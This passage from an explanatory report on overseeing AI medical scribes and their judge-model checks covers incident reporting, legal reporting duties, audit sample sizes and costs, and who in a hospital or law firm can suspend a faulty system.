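The on-call doctor and the patient were the first people who could have noticed that the emergency instruction was missing. Neither of them will see an audit form, so a hospital needs an easy way for staff and patients to report errors like this. A useful report identifies the note and describes the error. The hospital can then look up in the log the versions of the scribe, judge and rubric.

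A single report should lead to a search for similar notes. The hospital could use recordings or transcripts to find every visit in the past few months in which a doctor gave emergency advice, then check whether the notes include that advice. Reports can't replace audits, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported, but they can reveal a rare and serious fault that a sample of 300 would probably miss.

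The legal duty to report depends on whether the product is a medical device. In the United States, manufacturers must generally tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. In England, clinicians and patients can report problems with devices through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme. If a scribe isn't a device, the American rules don't apply, and the hospital should write a similar duty into its contract with the vendor. The contract should require the hospital and the vendor to report faults to each other, because a vendor that learns of a fault at one hospital needs to warn the others.

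The EU's AI Act also has a reporting duty for high-risk systems. For medical devices, existing device rules will mostly apply instead. A court's research tool could come under the Act's duty if its error led to a breach of fundamental rights. Law firms have no equivalent reporting system. Charlotin's public database collects some of the same information, but it includes only errors that reached a court decision, and many entries don't name the software.

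### Does expert review scale, and who pays for it?

An obvious objection is that clinicians can't read every note, which is why judge models exist. According to the FDA's minutes, an FDA scientist told the agency's advisory committee in November 2024 that expert evaluation is resource-intensive and subjective, but that model-based evaluation benefits from careful oversight.

The number of notes a hospital needs to audit depends on how rare a fault it wants to rule out, and hardly at all on how many notes there are. A random sample of 300 gives almost the same upper bound on the fault rate whether it comes from 10,000 notes or a million. The table assumes that auditors find no faults and spend ten minutes on each note.

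| Notes audited | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

A large hospital or a vendor can spare 50 hours. The objection is much stronger for rare faults. A fault in one note in 10,000 would affect 100 patients a week at a vendor that produces a million notes a week, and ruling it out would take several clinicians a full year. The hours also multiply if the hospital wants a separate answer for each specialty or language. Checking 300 notes in each of 20 specialties would take 1,000 hours. For rare faults, targeted samples, fact-listing checks and incident reports are more practical than a larger random sample, though none of them can put a firm limit on the rate.

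The vendor should pay for most of the auditing and for testing each new version of the judge, because only the vendor can fix a fault in the model or the rubric. But a vendor that chooses and pays the auditors has a reason to prefer lenient ones. A hospital can reduce this problem by drawing the sample itself and having its own clinicians repeat part of the review. The hospital also needs some local data, because its patients and templates may differ from those of other hospitals.

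Many hospitals will struggle to do even that. When he was FDA commissioner, Robert Califf said he didn't believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, MedTech Dive reports. Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals using the same models share what they learn from monitoring, which wouldn't require sharing patient data. Legal malpractice insurers have an interest in audits and could offer lower premiums to firms that run them.

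### Who can stop the system?

The hospital should name one person who can suspend the scribe or its check without the vendor's agreement, and a deputy for nights and weekends. That person shouldn't be the manager who bought the product, who would have to admit that the purchase had gone wrong. Kellogg and colleagues add that an organisation needs to decide who is accountable for finding the cause of a decline, because detecting it isn't enough.

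A hospital can usually respond to a fault without stopping the whole system. If the audit finds that the check misses follow-up instructions, the hospital can keep using the scribe but remove the green tick, tell doctors why and give them more time for each note. If the fault is in the scribe, the hospital can go back to the previous version, provided the vendor still offers it and the developer hasn't retired the model behind it.

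Switching off a check can also do harm. As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, a judge that blocks unsafe outputs or sends urgent cases to a doctor is a safeguard, so the hospital should test its replacement before launch. If the replacement is a doctor who writes her own notes, she must still be able to write them. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, because a hospital whose staff have lost the skill will find it hard to take a failing system offline.

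When the EU's high-risk rules take effect, hospitals and courts will have to suspend a covered system and inform the vendor and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A law firm has no such duty for its drafting software, but a partner can immediately tell her colleagues to stop relying on its "citation confirmed" message, since they already have to read the cases themselves.
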